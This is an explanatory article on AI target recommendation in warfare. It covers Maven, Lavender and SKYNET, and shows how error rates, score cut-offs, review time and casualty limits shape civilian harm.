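# How error rates in AI target recommendation become accepted levels of civilian harm

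## How a person or building becomes an approved target

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, match a weapon to it and check the result. A target may be a building, a vehicle, a radar or a person. For a long time, intelligence staff found targets by piecing together reports and pictures by hand. Several militaries now also use software that searches surveillance data for likely targets. This kind of program is a recommender, which scores or ranks possible targets and passes the highest to people, who decide what to do about them.

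Some AI target recommendations are wrong. Whether a wrong recommendation leads to a death depends partly on the software's accuracy and partly on three settings that people choose: the score at which a recommendation counts as a target, the time someone has to check it, and the number of bystanders a strike is allowed to kill. Each setting applies at a different stage between raw intelligence and a strike.

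### From an intelligence report to a strike

The United States publishes its process for approving targets in *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the Joint Chiefs of Staff's doctrine for targeting by forces from more than one service. Other militaries organize the work differently, and even allies disagree about what a target is. The United States has entered a formal reservation to the definition in NATO doctrine, which is broader than the American one.

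An analyst on the intelligence staff may have to judge whether a building is an arms store or a shop. The analyst works from the commander's guidance about which kinds of target matter, and from drone video, satellite images, intercepted calls and informants' reports. If the analyst concludes that the building holds weapons, he or she proposes it for attack, which is called a target nomination. A targeting officer (a "targeteer" in American usage) helps to build an electronic target folder with the building's location, its use to the enemy, the points a weapon should hit and any legal notes. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* gives a similar example, in which the folder holds the evidence that a building is an insurgent weapons cache rather than a general store full of civilians.

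Every later step depends on that identification. American doctrine allows intelligence agencies to re-examine targets that carry a high risk of mischaracterisation, a step it calls vetting. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise against requiring it for every target because the agencies' analysts could not keep up. The agencies' conclusions also do not bind the commander. A commander may therefore skip the check best suited to catching a shop mistaken for an arms store.

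Next, a board validates the nomination. Its members ask whether the target serves the commander's objectives and whether an attack would comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, the orders that set out when forces may fight. They have a no-strike list of hospitals, schools, embassies, religious sites and other protected places. A military lawyer reviews the choice of target and gives advice but does not make the decision. A board that works from the target folder can repeat an error in it and reach a legally sound conclusion based on a wrong description of the building.

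Trained staff then match possible weapons to the building and prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of the harm to nearby civilians and civilian objects. If the estimate is high, the decision can move up the chain of command, as far as the defense secretary or the president. The doctrine also forbids basing the decision on a casualty figure alone.

The commander of the joint force, or a delegate, approves a ranked list of targets, and planners assign aircraft, missiles or other forces to them. Before the attack, operators confirm by eye, or from electronic and other signatures, that they have the right target. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful. Afterwards, staff carry out battle damage assessment, a staged review of what the weapon hit and with what effect. They also assess how the munition performed and what collateral damage it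 did, and recommend whether to strike again. None of these assessments in itself establishes whether the building was an arms store.

The pace of approval varies widely. Retired US general David Deptula recalls in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that planners in the 2015 campaign against Islamic State in Syria told him that approving one target could take more than 45 days. Targets that turn up during the current day's operations go through a compressed sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The Joint Chiefs want the same standard of intelligence for these targets, but accept that staff may know them in less detail.

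### Where software enters

*Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, lists the targeting tasks that AI tools now perform or assist. These include merging intelligence feeds, spotting objects, proposing courses of action, pairing weapons with targets, estimating collateral damage and assessing strikes. According to the paper, no algorithm takes in the raw data and puts out an approved target.

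The main American platform is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir built for the Pentagon. It merges many intelligence feeds on one map, marks possible targets that image-recognition models have found, and lets a user go from a detection to a strike order without changing systems. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said that a few mouse clicks make something a detection, which then moves into a workflow (DefenseScoop, 2026). The software can also rank aircraft or other weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel. The US military uses Maven in every combatant command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). NATO has its own version, which it says reached full technical operational capability in June (NATO, 2026).

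AI target recommendation appeals to militaries because it is fast. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that US forces used the system to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, ten times what had been possible before. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a cell of roughly 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. The exercise result compares performance and staffing, and CSIS gives no count of wrong identifications alongside it, so the result does not establish CSIS's conclusion that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour.

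Palantir also makes a tool for the collateral damage step. It searches a circle around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar sites, using the no-strike list and any other data the customer adds. The user sets the radius, the data to search and the number of checks, a Palantir engineer told Air & Space Forces Magazine. With an old list or a small circle, the tool will find fewer civilians, regardless of how many are there.

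Two Israeli systems are closer to pure recommenders. The Gospel generates lists of buildings and other structures to attack, including tunnels and the family homes of suspected militants. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), Lavender gives residents of Gaza a score for the suspected likelihood that they belong to an armed group. The scale runs from 1 to 100 (Fortune, 2024).

The score probably comes from a technique called positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers give a model the records of people the military already suspects and of a much larger population it has not classified. The model picks out traits that the suspects share, then looks for those traits in everyone else. Human Rights Watch infers some of the likely traits from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. They include being in a chat group with a suspected militant and repeatedly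 changing phones or addresses, as people fleeing bombardment also do.

Intelligence officers and the Israeli military (IDF) have given conflicting accounts of how the military uses Lavender. Six unnamed officers told the journalist Yuval Abraham (*‘Lavender’*, 2024) that in the first weeks of the war the army relied on the system almost completely and treated its output much like a human decision. The IDF told the Guardian that it has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must verify each target independently.

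That denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 presentation in which the head of data science at Unit 8200 described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. It is harder to establish what people did with the output. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* reasonably points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to the systems. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that in both accounts software helps to sort the intelligence and a person is involved afterwards. The accounts differ on how much that person does.

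### Why a recommender is not an autonomous weapon

An AI recommender suggests a target, as a name, a building or a box on a screen, and people still have to approve the target, find it and send a weapon. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without any further human decision once someone has switched it on. The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore class targeting automation as decision support, and they warn targeting staff not to rely on it in place of their own expertise.

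Unlike an autonomous weapon, a recommender gives a person the chance to notice a mistake before it kills someone. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) argue in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* that high speed and volume lead reviewers to approve outputs without examining the underlying intelligence. If a reviewer approves everything, a recommender's mistakes harm people just as an autonomous weapon's would. Commanders and analysts are still legally accountable for the strike, however carefully the reviewer checked it.

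### Misidentified targets and bystanders

Civilians die in these strikes in two ways. The first is misidentification, when an attacker mistakes a civilian, a civilian building or a friendly force for an enemy target. On 28 February 2026, US forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, and killed at least 157 people, 120 of them schoolchildren, by Woodcock and Dorsey's count. Reporting points to out-of-date records as the cause. Four and a half months later, the US Defense Department had still not issued an official statement.

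Bystanders die because they are near the target, as when a bomb hits the right building and also kills the family next door. Houston Cantwell, a retired US brigadier general, described facing this risk to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In 2010 he was flying over Afghanistan when gunmen in a town opened fire on an American convoy. He could see where the fire came from, and bombing those positions would have been lawful. He and his wingman held back because their 500-pound bombs would also have destroyed the neighbouring buildings. A gunship arrived 15 minutes later and destroyed the firing positions.

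Better identification would have prevented the deaths in Minab, but it would not have protected the people in Cantwell's town, whose safety depended on the choice of weapon and on how many deaths the pilots would accept.

A collateral damage estimate covers the people around a target but not the target himself, so it leaves out a man whom the software has wrongly marked as a fighter. It does include his wife and children if the bomb is meant for his house, but the commander then weighs their lives against a military gain that does not exist. Similarly, staff who mistake a school for a military site have no reason to count pupils.

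Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law governing armed conflict, apply to choosing targets. Distinction permits attacks only on fighters, military objectives, and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage the attacker expects. The duty of precautions requires those planning an attack to do everything feasible to verify the target and limit civilian harm. Misidentification is mainly a problem of distinction, and bystander deaths are mainly a problem of proportionality, while the duty of precautions covers both. How certain an attacker must be before firing is a separate legal question.

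### The three settings

When a model scores people from 1 to 100, someone has to choose the score cut-off, above which a person is treated as a target in the next step. Israeli officers choose it for Lavender, according to the reports that Human Rights Watch relies on. Lowering the cut-off adds people to the list without any change to the software. Some of them will be fighters whom the higher cut-off missed, but they will also look less like the known suspects, so precision, the share of recommended targets that are correctly identified, will usually fall.

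Review time is how long a person has to check one nomination before approving or rejecting it. One of Abraham's sources said he spent about 20 seconds on each, enough to check that the person Lavender had marked was male. The independent verification the IDF describes would take much longer. An order can set the review time, but often the workload will determine it without anyone deciding how much time is enough. If 20 reviewers each work eight hours a day, they can spend four hours on each nomination when there are 40 a day, but under ten minutes when there are 1,000.

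The third setting, the limit on bystander deaths, is the number of nearby civilians a commander may expect to kill in striking a given target. Strikes above the limit may be banned outright or, as with the American non-combatant casualty value, may need a more senior person's approval. In the Syrian campaign that Deptula described, the limit for some targets was zero, with complete certainty required, and he blames rules of that sort for the 45-day waits. In Gaza, Israel reportedly raised its threshold from one civilian to 15 for each high-level Hamas operative, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The IDF says it assesses the expected harm and military advantage for each target individually, not by category. Staff apply any such limit to mistaken targets as well as real ones, because at the time of approval they do not know which are which.

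## What a stated error rate measures

Staff who approve strikes may have a figure for how often the software is wrong, but such figures are easy to misread. "90 percent accurate" can mean that a program correctly classified 90 percent of the people it examined, that 90 percent of the people it marked as fighters are fighters, or that it found 90 percent of the fighters in the area. Sometimes the figure is only the confidence score that the software attaches to its own output. The same program can do very well on one of these measures and very badly on another.

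### Counting right and wrong calls

A hypothetical recommender searches records on one million people, 10,000 of whom are fighters. It finds 80 percent of the fighters and wrongly marks 1 percent of everyone else as fighters. The following table shows the results from these invented figures.

| | Fighters | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked as a target | 8,000 | 9,900 | 17,900 |
| Not marked | 2,000 | 980,100 | 982,100 |
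| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is the share of real targets that the system finds, here 8,000 of the 10,000 fighters, or 80 percent. Engineers sometimes report this as a miss rate of 20 percent. The false positive rate is the share of non-targets that the system marks as targets, here 9,900 of 990,000, or 1 percent. Precision is the share of marked people who are targets, here 8,000 of 17,900, or about 45 percent.

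Most of the people on this list are therefore civilians, even though the software left out 99 percent of the civilians it examined. There are 99 civilians for every fighter, so the 1 percent of civilians on the list outnumber the 80 percent of fighters on it. A reviewer looking at a name from the list faces a 55 percent chance that it belongs to a civilian, although any one civilian has a 1 percent chance of being listed.

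Overall accuracy, the share of all calls that are right, hides the problem. The program made 988,100 correct calls out of a million, so it is 98.8 percent accurate, but a program that marked nobody would be 99 percent accurate.

Precision is the easiest of these figures to measure, because staff only need to check a sample of the names on the list. According to Abraham's sources, the Israeli army's 90 percent figure for Lavender came from such a check. Recall is much harder to measure, because someone would have to search the other 982,100 people by a different method to find the fighters the software missed.

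### How the base rate changes precision

The 45 percent in the example depends on the base rate, the share of real targets in the whole population being searched. The general formula is:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

Keeping recall at 80 percent and the false positive rate at 1 percent, and changing only the number of fighters, gives very different lists.

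| Fighters per million people | Correct marks | Wrong marks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 80,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 8,000 | 9,900 | 45% |
| 1,000 | 800 | 9,990 | 7% |

A developer who tested this program on a group in which one person in ten was a fighter could truthfully report 90 percent precision. If a unit then ran the same program on a city where one person in a thousand was a fighter, 93 percent of the people it listed would not be fighters.

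Military planners use a version of this reasoning when they decide where to trust an algorithm. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) discusses a possible war in the western Pacific. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter and author of a book on the Pentagon's Project Maven, had heard the argument that US forces could accept more errors in a stretch of sea that civilian ships had already left. Almost every vessel still there would be hostile, so the base rate would be high. Mistakes would also do less harm, because, as Manson told Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, a miss at sea hits water rather than the civilians it would hit in a city. The argument depends on civilians having left the area, which the detection software cannot guarantee.

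Staff can also improve precision by raising the score cut-off, but this lowers recall. Suppose a higher cut-off in the original example halves recall to 40 percent and reduces the false positive rate to 0.1 percent. The list now holds 4,000 fighters and 990 civilians, a precision of 80 percent. The change removes 8,910 civilians and 4,000 fighters from the list. Someone has to decide whether to raise the cut-off, and a commander short of targets has a reason not to.

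### SKYNET

This arithmetic applied to SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that scored phone users in Pakistan by how closely their behaviour resembled that of al-Qaeda couriers, who carry messages by hand for leaders wary of electronic communication. The agency's internal slides from June 2012, published in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), describe a search through about 55 million phones. The programme used 80 features drawn from metadata, meaning records of where and when people used their phones, not from what they said.

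The analysts had only seven pairs of phone numbers and SIM identities that they attributed to known couriers. They set aside one pair at a time, trained the program on the rest, and checked how highly it scored the omitted pair compared with 100,000 randomly chosen Pakistani phones. They assumed none of the random phones belonged to a target.

The analysts' first method compared each phone with an average of the couriers' phones. When set to find half the couriers, it falsely flagged 20 percent of the other phones. A random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, also missed half the couriers, but its false alarm rate was 0.18 percent. The analysts then added training examples by pulling phone numbers from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier" and keeping those with "interesting" travel patterns. This lowered the false alarm rate to 0.008 percent, with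 half the couriers still missed.

Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculated that a false positive rate of 0.18 percent, applied to 55 million phones, produces about 99,000 wrong marks. The lower rate produces 4,400. Precision also depends on how many couriers there were, which the slides do not give. If there were 1,000, the program would find 500 of them, and precision would be about 0.5 percent at the higher false positive rate and 10 percent at the lower one. Even at the lower rate, about nine in ten of the people marked would not be couriers.

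Those rates are uncertain because they rest on so few cases. A rate of 0.008 percent on 100,000 phones amounts to eight phones, and a recall of 50 percent on seven couriers rests on three or four successes. Patrick Ball, director of research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine (*Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*) that the random forest was a good algorithm but that the NSA's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative, and its validation inadequate. He had also warned about testing a model on the records used to train it, in remarks quoted in The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016). The NSA's method of setting each courier aside largely addresses that problem, but not the objection about the sample, since seven couriers from al-Qaeda's senior leadership network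 may have little in common with couriers elsewhere.

The analysts tried a different check on the full population. Of the 500 highest-scoring phones, 21 were already "tasked", meaning the agency had singled them out for surveillance. Chance alone would have produced fewer than one. The analysts took this as a sign that they were on the right track, and it does suggest that the program found something real. But it doesn't measure precision, because the other 479 phones may have belonged to undiscovered couriers or to bus drivers, and the agency may have been wrong about some of the 21.

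Sources disagree on whether any of this led to a strike. Ars Technica argued in February 2016 that the programme may have mislabelled thousands of innocent people, "possibly resulting in their untimely demise". It cited a former NSA and CIA director's statement that "we kill people based on metadata", and the thousands of people killed by drones in Pakistan since 2004. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that the algorithm more likely had an advisory role, with analysts making the final decisions. Just Security's *How Should International Law Deal With Doubt in the Era of Drones* also considers it unlikely that SKYNET selected targets by itself, and more likely that metadata was one of several sources of intelligence.

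The documents favour the more cautious reading. The NSA analysts called their results preliminary and wrote that much work remained. A second NSA presentation, also from The Intercept, lists the courier models beside many other analyses, such as searches for repeated visits to places of interest, and includes a stage at which analysts sort the results. An intelligence service also has good reason to follow a courier rather than kill him, because he may lead it to the people he works for. None of the published slides connects a SKYNET score to a particular strike, but they do not rule out a connection. Popular Science points out that outsiders do not know how the agency later refined the program, or whether it dropped it.

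The dispute matters for judging the error rate. If SKYNET gave analysts a list of phones to look at more closely, a precision of 10 percent might have been a great success, since almost no phones belonged to couriers. A wrong mark would have wasted some work and intruded on someone's privacy. The same output would be indefensible if it were used as a list of people to kill.

### What counts as a correct answer

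One of SKYNET's highest-scoring phones belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. Ars Technica presents this as a bizarre result, since Zaidan's work took him to areas with militant activity to interview insurgents. The NSA slide labelled him a member of al-Qaeda, which he has denied. The program had succeeded in finding someone who travels and uses his phone like a courier, but as a search for al-Qaeda's messengers, it had ranked a journalist near the top. Whether he counts as a hit or a false positive depends on which of these groups the tester is trying to identify.

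"Lawful target" is narrower than most of the labels that software can learn. Just Security notes that membership of a suspect network is not enough to make someone targetable, because targetability depends largely on what a person does. A test against the looser label will therefore overstate how many people on a list an attacker may lawfully strike. Suppose 90 percent of the people on a list belong to an armed group, the law permits attacks on 70 percent of those members, and none of the non-members is a lawful target. The tester could report 90 percent precision even though only 63 percent of the people on the list are lawful targets. Similar gaps arise with objects, since even perfect recognition of trucks does not show whose they are.

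The right answer can also be hard to establish. On a training range, testers know what they have put there. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes a 2020 exercise at Fort Liberty, North Carolina, in which an AI program picked out a decommissioned tank in satellite pictures and soldiers confirmed it. Testers can't check a suspected militant in a city this way, so they have to compare the software's output with the judgement of intelligence analysts, who may be relying on the same phone records. If analysts and software both treat frequent changes of phone as a sign of militancy, they will agree that a displaced civilian who has changed phones is a militant, and the test will record a correct identification.

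### When conditions change

Even a careful test measures performance only under its own conditions. According to the Modern War Institute (2026), a research centre at West Point, machine-learning algorithms identify patterns reliably only in operational environments like those they were trained in.

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (2021) reported an account by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, of a test of an experimental target recognition program. The program first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly overhead. The program was right perhaps 25 percent of the time, although its confidence was 90 percent.

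Simpson blamed the training data. He was rightly more worried by the false confidence than by the low accuracy. A model calculates its confidence score from patterns in its training data, so the score can stay high for inputs that those data did not cover. A score of 90 means a 90 percent chance of being right only if someone has checked that about nine in ten outputs with that score are correct, and the check holds only for conditions like those in which it was done. An officer who treated the confidence in Simpson's test as an error rate would have expected one mistake in ten and got seven or eight. Lavender's scores are not automatically probabilities either.

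Developers of driverless cars can deal with this problem by collecting more pictures of streets and pedestrians. Militaries have far fewer pictures of an enemy's missiles, and those may all show the missiles from one angle. To make up for the shortage, some researchers use real images to generate artificial ones, which Defense One calls synthetic training data.

Weather and terrain have caused similar trouble in actual wars. Manson told Bateman that when Russia invaded in February 2022, the American algorithms were not adapted to Ukraine, snow or tanks.

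Bateman and Manson describe how US staff gathered more satellite pictures and called on technology companies to retrain the algorithms overnight, after which the software began to find Russian tanks. Any error rate measured before the retraining was out of date by the next morning, whether the actual rate had risen or fallen. Smaller changes can also affect performance. Manson told Hendrix that ocean spray on a drone boat's lens sometimes stopped an algorithm from tracking a ship.

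Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Katie Livingstone of Air Force Times in March 2026 that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are camouflaged. That figure measures recall, not how often the software marks the wrong thing. Old data cause a different kind of failure, in which a program recognizes a building correctly but the record of its use is years out of date, as reporting suggests happened at Minab.

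### Maven's published figures

The few public performance figures for Project Maven, the Pentagon effort that produced the Maven Smart System, do not all measure the same thing. In its first field trial, in the Middle East in late 2017, the software analysed video from a small drone. UAS Vision reported that the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60 percent of the time after a few days, and around 80 percent just over a week into the trial, after several software updates.

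Operators in Somalia had a worse experience. The software examined each video frame separately, so its marks flickered as it found and lost objects, and analysts soon stopped using it. After Maven staff helped them adjust it, it detected a person hiding in bushes whom human screeners had missed. But more than half of its detections were wrong, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, which means its precision was below 50 percent. A tool like this can still help an analyst who has time to dismiss the false detections.

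The most widely quoted figures come from data Bloomberg published in 2024. Maven correctly identified objects about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts working with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of the Bloomberg report, adds that the training data came disproportionately from deserts and that performance fell elsewhere. Maven's rate dropped below 30 percent in bad weather or poor visibility, according to Air Force Times.

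These numbers show that Maven was then well behind the analysts at recognizing objects, and that its performance varied widely with conditions. They do not show that 40 percent of its proposed targets were wrong, because that depends on how many false detections it made and how often people removed them before nominating a target. They also do not show how well a person and the software perform together.

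Air Force Times quoted the 2024 figures in the present tense in writing about the Iran war two years later, although the software had changed. It also reported that Maven now uses Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by importance, which an object detection rate does not measure. Manson told Bateman in March 2026 that the public still needed concrete examples of where an algorithm is and isn't reliable.

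The Pentagon has since reported that two tools meant to protect civilians, a new civilian map layer for Maven and an AI assistant, cut the time needed to validate information about the civilian environment by 97 percent in an Army exercise. Shoker and Dorsey object in *Testing the Limits* that nobody has independently verified the result and that saving time is not the same as improving accuracy. The figure does not show how many schools or homes the faster check missed.

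## How a sample check authorised Lavender's target lists in Gaza

Before October 2023, the Israeli military used the term "human target" for a senior militant whom its lawyers believed it could lawfully kill at home, even with civilians around him. The list held a few dozen people. For each one, an officer cross-checked the evidence of his rank, found his address and worked out when he was there. Six intelligence officers told Abraham, who was reporting for the Israeli-Palestinian outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, that the military extended the term to every member of Hamas's armed wing after the Hamas-led attack of 7 October. The new category covered tens of thousands of people, and Israel had not routinely tracked the junior ones. The officers said the military turned to Lavender to find them.

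Israel disputes much of what follows.

### From known militants to a list

Lavender scored almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million residents by how closely they resembled the known members of Hamas and of Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group, in its training records. Some of those records described people who were not fighters. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely, and included civil defence workers and employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry. A rescue worker mislabelled in training data can cause further errors, because his phone habits become part of the pattern that the program looks for in everyone else. The source said this made Lavender more likely to pick out civilians.

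The officers said the people Lavender typically marked in error included police, civil defence workers, militants' relatives, men who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that a militant had once owned.

### The check and the approval

At first, officers used Lavender only as an auxiliary tool. Then intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and found that it had identified affiliation with Hamas correctly in 90 percent of cases. Based on that result, the sources said, the army gave general approval to adopt Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war.

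From then on, officers were to treat Lavender's marking of a person almost as an order. They did not have to find out why the program had chosen someone or look at the raw intelligence. The sample result had replaced the case that an officer once had to make against each individual. One source said, "Mistakes were treated statistically." The only remaining steps were a 20-second check that the person was male and then an estimate of bystander deaths.

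Some officers defended this. One argued that a senior commander was worth an analyst's time but a junior militant was not, and said he was willing to accept some mistaken attacks. B., a senior officer, said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. B. has a point, because angry and exhausted analysts also make mistakes. Their error rate might have been higher than 10 percent, but nobody has published one for the manual process. The army could also have used the software and kept the analysts' examination, though this would have produced fewer targets.

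The government wanted more targets. About 48 hours into the war, the chief of staff told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army did not have 5,000 approved targets. Ben Daniel (2026) recounts the exchange in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, citing the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. B. described the same pressure further down the ranks, where superiors shouted at officers to bring more targets. He said that on days when nobody left on the list had a high enough score, "we attacked at a lower threshold".

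At its peak, Lavender marked 37,000 people. Four of the six officers gave a similar total, and B. said the number changed all the time, depending on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is".

### The Israeli military's denial

The IDF told +972 and Local Call that it does not use artificial intelligence to incriminate people, and it denied that a kill list of this kind exists. It sent a longer reply to the Guardian, which had received the officers' accounts from +972. In that reply, published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the IDF called some of the claims "baseless in fact" and attributed others to a flawed understanding of military directives and international law, without specifying which were which. It said Lavender was simply a database, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack.

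The fullest denial is a statement by the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, which sets out who has to act before a strike:

- A trained intelligence analyst identifies the target, after independently examining the evidence that the person or object meets the legal definition of one.
- An authorised intelligence officer approves the identification.
- An operational commander decides whether to strike, after a separate assessment of the military advantage and civilian harm expected from that strike.

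These rules forbid treating a person as a target solely because he appears in Lavender. The IDF says its tools make analysis more precise and less prone to error. It rejects as "completely false" the claims that the systems autonomously select targets and that the military uses them to strike in breach of international law.

Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, broadly support this description. According to Opinio Juris, they say such tools do only preliminary work, and lawyers and more senior intelligence officers then examine the recommendations. Mimran, a former legal adviser to the IDF, says these reviewers sometimes send a proposed target back.

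### Where the accounts conflict

The disagreement is partly about words. The officers never said that Lavender launched strikes by itself, so denying that it selects targets autonomously does not contradict most of their account. A table of scores also becomes a target list only when someone applies a cut-off. But Space War observed that Israel claims the right to attack any Hamas member, which in effect makes a database of supposed members a list of potential targets.

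The officers say Lavender predicts who is a militant, but the IDF told the Guardian that it has no system that tries to do this. The 2023 presentation by Unit 8200's head of data science counts against that denial. In it he also said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." Three people familiar with Lavender also described its scores to The Washington Post. The evidence on this point is heavily against the IDF, whose longer statement does not repeat the denial in that form.

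The IDF and the officers also contradict each other on whether an analyst independently examined each person before a strike. Opinio Juris suggests that the IDF is describing how the process should work, while the officers are describing how people used the tools in practice. That would reconcile the two accounts if analysts had simply ignored the rule, but the officers say the army told them they could skip the examination. A commander may have given that permission in defiance of the standing procedure. The procedure would then exist, as the IDF says, but the IDF's assurance that an analyst always identifies the target would still be false.

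Two of the Post's sources said that the military used to require two pieces of human-derived intelligence to support a Lavender prediction, but reduced this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said that poorly trained troops in the Gaza division sometimes attacked people with no corroboration at all, and another person said that at certain times the only requirement was that the target was male. These accounts support the claim that the military relaxed its checks, but a rule requiring one piece of evidence is still much stricter than a general approval to act on the list. The IDF told the Post that its tools had, if anything, "minimised collateral damage" and made the process more accurate.

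Almost all the testimony is anonymous. Cox, a former military lawyer commenting on the Opinio Juris article, warned that unnamed sources may or may not be unbiased and well informed. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, similarly doubts that the witnesses in a later film by Abraham and Rachel Szor had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe. The film draws on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. It is only partly independent evidence, because Abraham and Szor (2026) explain in *‘NAZA’* that they had already published some of the testimony as news reports. Ynetnews also carried the 90 percent figure, but took it from the Guardian's version of the same accounts.

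The officers' dates are also hard to reconcile. One, E., said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only the first week or two of the war and stopped mainly to save bombs. Others said that the general approval of Lavender's lists came about two weeks in, and one said that the military began tracking everyone Lavender had marked a few weeks later, when ground forces entered Gaza. If E. is right, much of the mass bombing came before the approval, and the sample check authorised fewer strikes than Abraham's account implies. But the officers may have misremembered the dates.

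The account of the sample check comes only from Abraham's sources. The IDF has not specifically denied it, and neither its reply to the Guardian nor its longer statement mentions a sample, an error rate or a cut-off.

### What a few hundred checks can establish

Suppose the officers are right about the check, and that "several hundred" means 300 people. A result of 90 percent means that the staff confirmed 270 and rejected 30. Another random sample from the same list would have given a slightly different number. The usual 95 percent margin for this kind of error is

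1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.034

or about 3.4 percentage points. The share of the whole list that would have passed the same check was therefore probably between 86.6 and 93.4 percent. With 200 people the margin would be 4.2 points, and with 500 it would be 2.6. For a quick test in the middle of a war, this is respectable, and a bigger sample would not have cured its main weaknesses.

Abraham reports that the staff checked for affiliation with Hamas, yet he later treats the remaining 10 percent as the only people on the list outside its military wing. Hamas also governed Gaza and employed police and civil servants. If 30 of the 270 confirmed people were affiliated only in that sense, then 240 of the 300, or 80 percent, belonged to the armed wing. Former members raise the same problem. A soldier told the Post that some troops had become worried that nobody was confirming whether the people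 they identified were still active members.

A check of names can also miss errors about who is using a phone. B. said most of Lavender's errors arose when a Hamas member gave his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man, whom the air force would then bomb at home with his family. A tester who checked only whether the phone's registered owner belonged to Hamas would have marked all of these cases as correct. Abraham's sources do not say whether the testers checked who was using each phone.

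The sample check's result also went out of date. One source said Palestinians changed phones constantly during the war because they lost them or lent them to relatives. RUSI found no indication that the Israeli military was correcting its models while they were in use. According to B., officers checked the machine for mistakes at first but later stopped.

### Why 10 percent of 37,000 is not a count of mistakes

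Lavender's two best-known figures, 90 percent accuracy and a list of 37,000 people, do not give a reliable count of the people it wrongly marked. Applying a 10 percent error rate to 37,000 gives 3,700 people, or between about 2,400 and 5,000 after allowing for the sampling margin. But the accuracy figure comes from the list that staff sampled, which may have differed from the list at its longest, when it reached 37,000. The officers do not say when that peak occurred or what cut-off was in force at either time.

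An example with invented numbers shows how much the timing of the sample could matter. Suppose the staff sampled a list of 20,000 people, of whom 10 percent, or 2,000, were wrongly marked. Officers then lowered the cut-off and added 17,000 people with weaker scores, a quarter of whom were wrongly marked. The longer list would contain 6,250 mistakes, about 17 percent of the total. If the staff had instead sampled the list at its peak, the 10 percent error rate would apply to all 37,000 people, and the shorter lists used on other days would probably have been more accurate.

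B. also conflated two ways of making the list longer. Lowering the cut-off adds people who look less like the known militants, but only defining "Hamas operative" more broadly changes who counts as a correct identification. B. said that under the broader definition the machine began producing "all kinds of civil defense personnel, police officers". A tester would count a policeman as a success under the broad definition and an error under the narrow one, so the same list could have two different precisions.

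The air force did not strike everyone on the list. Officers copied names from it into tracking software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted them when a marked person entered his family's home. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to this software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. The sources don't give a total for how many of the 37,000 marked people the military attacked, so even a reliable count of those marked wrongly would not show how many people were killed by mistake.

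According to Screen Daily, viewers of the 2026 film learn that a "15% error rate" was considered acceptable. That figure may not refer to Lavender, so it is not evidence that the army loosened its standard from 10 percent to 15. Abraham told Screen Daily that mistakes were not the issue, because the military had killed civilians "with full knowledge".

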